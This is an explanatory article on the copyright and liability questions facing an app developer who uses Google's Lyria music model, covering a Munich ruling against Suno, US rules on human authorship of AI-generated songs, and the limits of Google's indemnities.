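Google's filters on lyrics and artists' voices are another difference. According to *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026), they target much the same conduct as the Munich ruling. The filters would make it harder to extract a famous song from Lyria as evidence. But the Munich court treated a memorised song inside the model as an infringing copy in its own right, and a filter does not remove that copy.

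A similar ruling against Google could affect developers even if nobody sued them. If a court ordered Google to withdraw Lyria from Germany, the holiday video app would lose its music there, perhaps at short notice.

The Munich court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the infringing songs. This is only partly reassuring for the app's maker, who uses Google's model but also provides a music service to her own customers. Suno both trained its model and offered it to the public, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility between Google, which trained the model, and the app's maker, who offers it to her customers.

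### Who owns a Lyria song?

Under the Gemini API terms, Google does not claim ownership of what a developer generates, but it may generate the same or similar content for other people. Developers may use the music commercially, as they may on Vertex AI, so the app's maker can charge customers for their songs as long as she follows Google's rules on prohibited uses.

Google has only promised not to claim the song for itself, which does not mean that she has a copyright in the music. Whether she can stop others from copying it depends on copyright law.

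In the United States, copyright protects only work with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner listed an AI system as its sole author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current AI systems to make them its authors. A long prompt with a tempo, a key and timestamps for each section probably wouldn't change that, since Lyria still determines the melody and returns a different song each time.

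People can still own the parts they create themselves:

| How the developer made the song | What US copyright probably protects |
|---|---|
| She described an instrumental in a prompt | Nothing in the music |
| She wrote the lyrics and Lyria set them to music | The lyrics, but not Lyria's melody or performance |
| She cut up several clips and arranged them creatively | Her selection and arrangement, but not the clips themselves |
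| She added her own guitar part | The guitar part |

A competitor could probably copy Lyria's ukulele introduction to the holiday song without infringing copyright, but not the verses if a person wrote them. Anyone who registers such a song with the Copyright Office must disclose the AI-generated material and claim only the human contribution. The lack of copyright may not matter for background music in a travel video, but it matters much more for a company that wants an exclusive jingle or plans to license songs to others.

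### Will Google pay if someone sues?

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Since 2023, Google Cloud has offered two kinds for its generative AI services. One covers claims that Google's training data infringed someone's rights. The other covers claims about the output of certain listed services, if the customer did not try to infringe.

Neither indemnity is likely to cover Clip or Pro, because Google Cloud's standard terms exclude preview products, even those that customers may use commercially. A business that needs protection should ask Google for it in writing before it releases any music.

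| Model and platform | Is an indemnity likely? |
|---|---|
| Clip or Pro on Vertex AI | No, because both are previews |
| Lyria 2 on Vertex AI | Possibly, because it is a stable product, but the customer should check Google's current list |
| Clip, Pro or Lyria 3.5 in the Gemini API | No, because the API's terms do not appear to include an equivalent promise |

Lyria 3.5 is no longer a preview in the Gemini API, but the Google Cloud indemnity doesn't cover its use there because that indemnity is part of a different contract. Google's general API terms can require a business to cover Google's costs if the business misuses the API and someone sues.

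If a songwriter claims that the chorus of a song made with Lyria copies hers, the app's developer would probably have to pay for their defence, even though they didn't choose the melody and had never heard the songwriter's song. In the United States, not knowing about the older song is generally no defence to infringement, although it can reduce the damages. The developer would have a stronger defence if the two songs shared only a style or a similar-sounding singer. US copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound, though a famous singer might still have a claim over the use of her voice.

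A song in a family's private video is very unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. For a national advertising campaign, it makes sense to have someone compare the melody with existing songs first, and to keep the prompt and original file as a record of how the song was made. If the app's maker sells the song to a business client, her contract should not promise exclusive rights or protection from lawsuits unless she is prepared to provide them herself.
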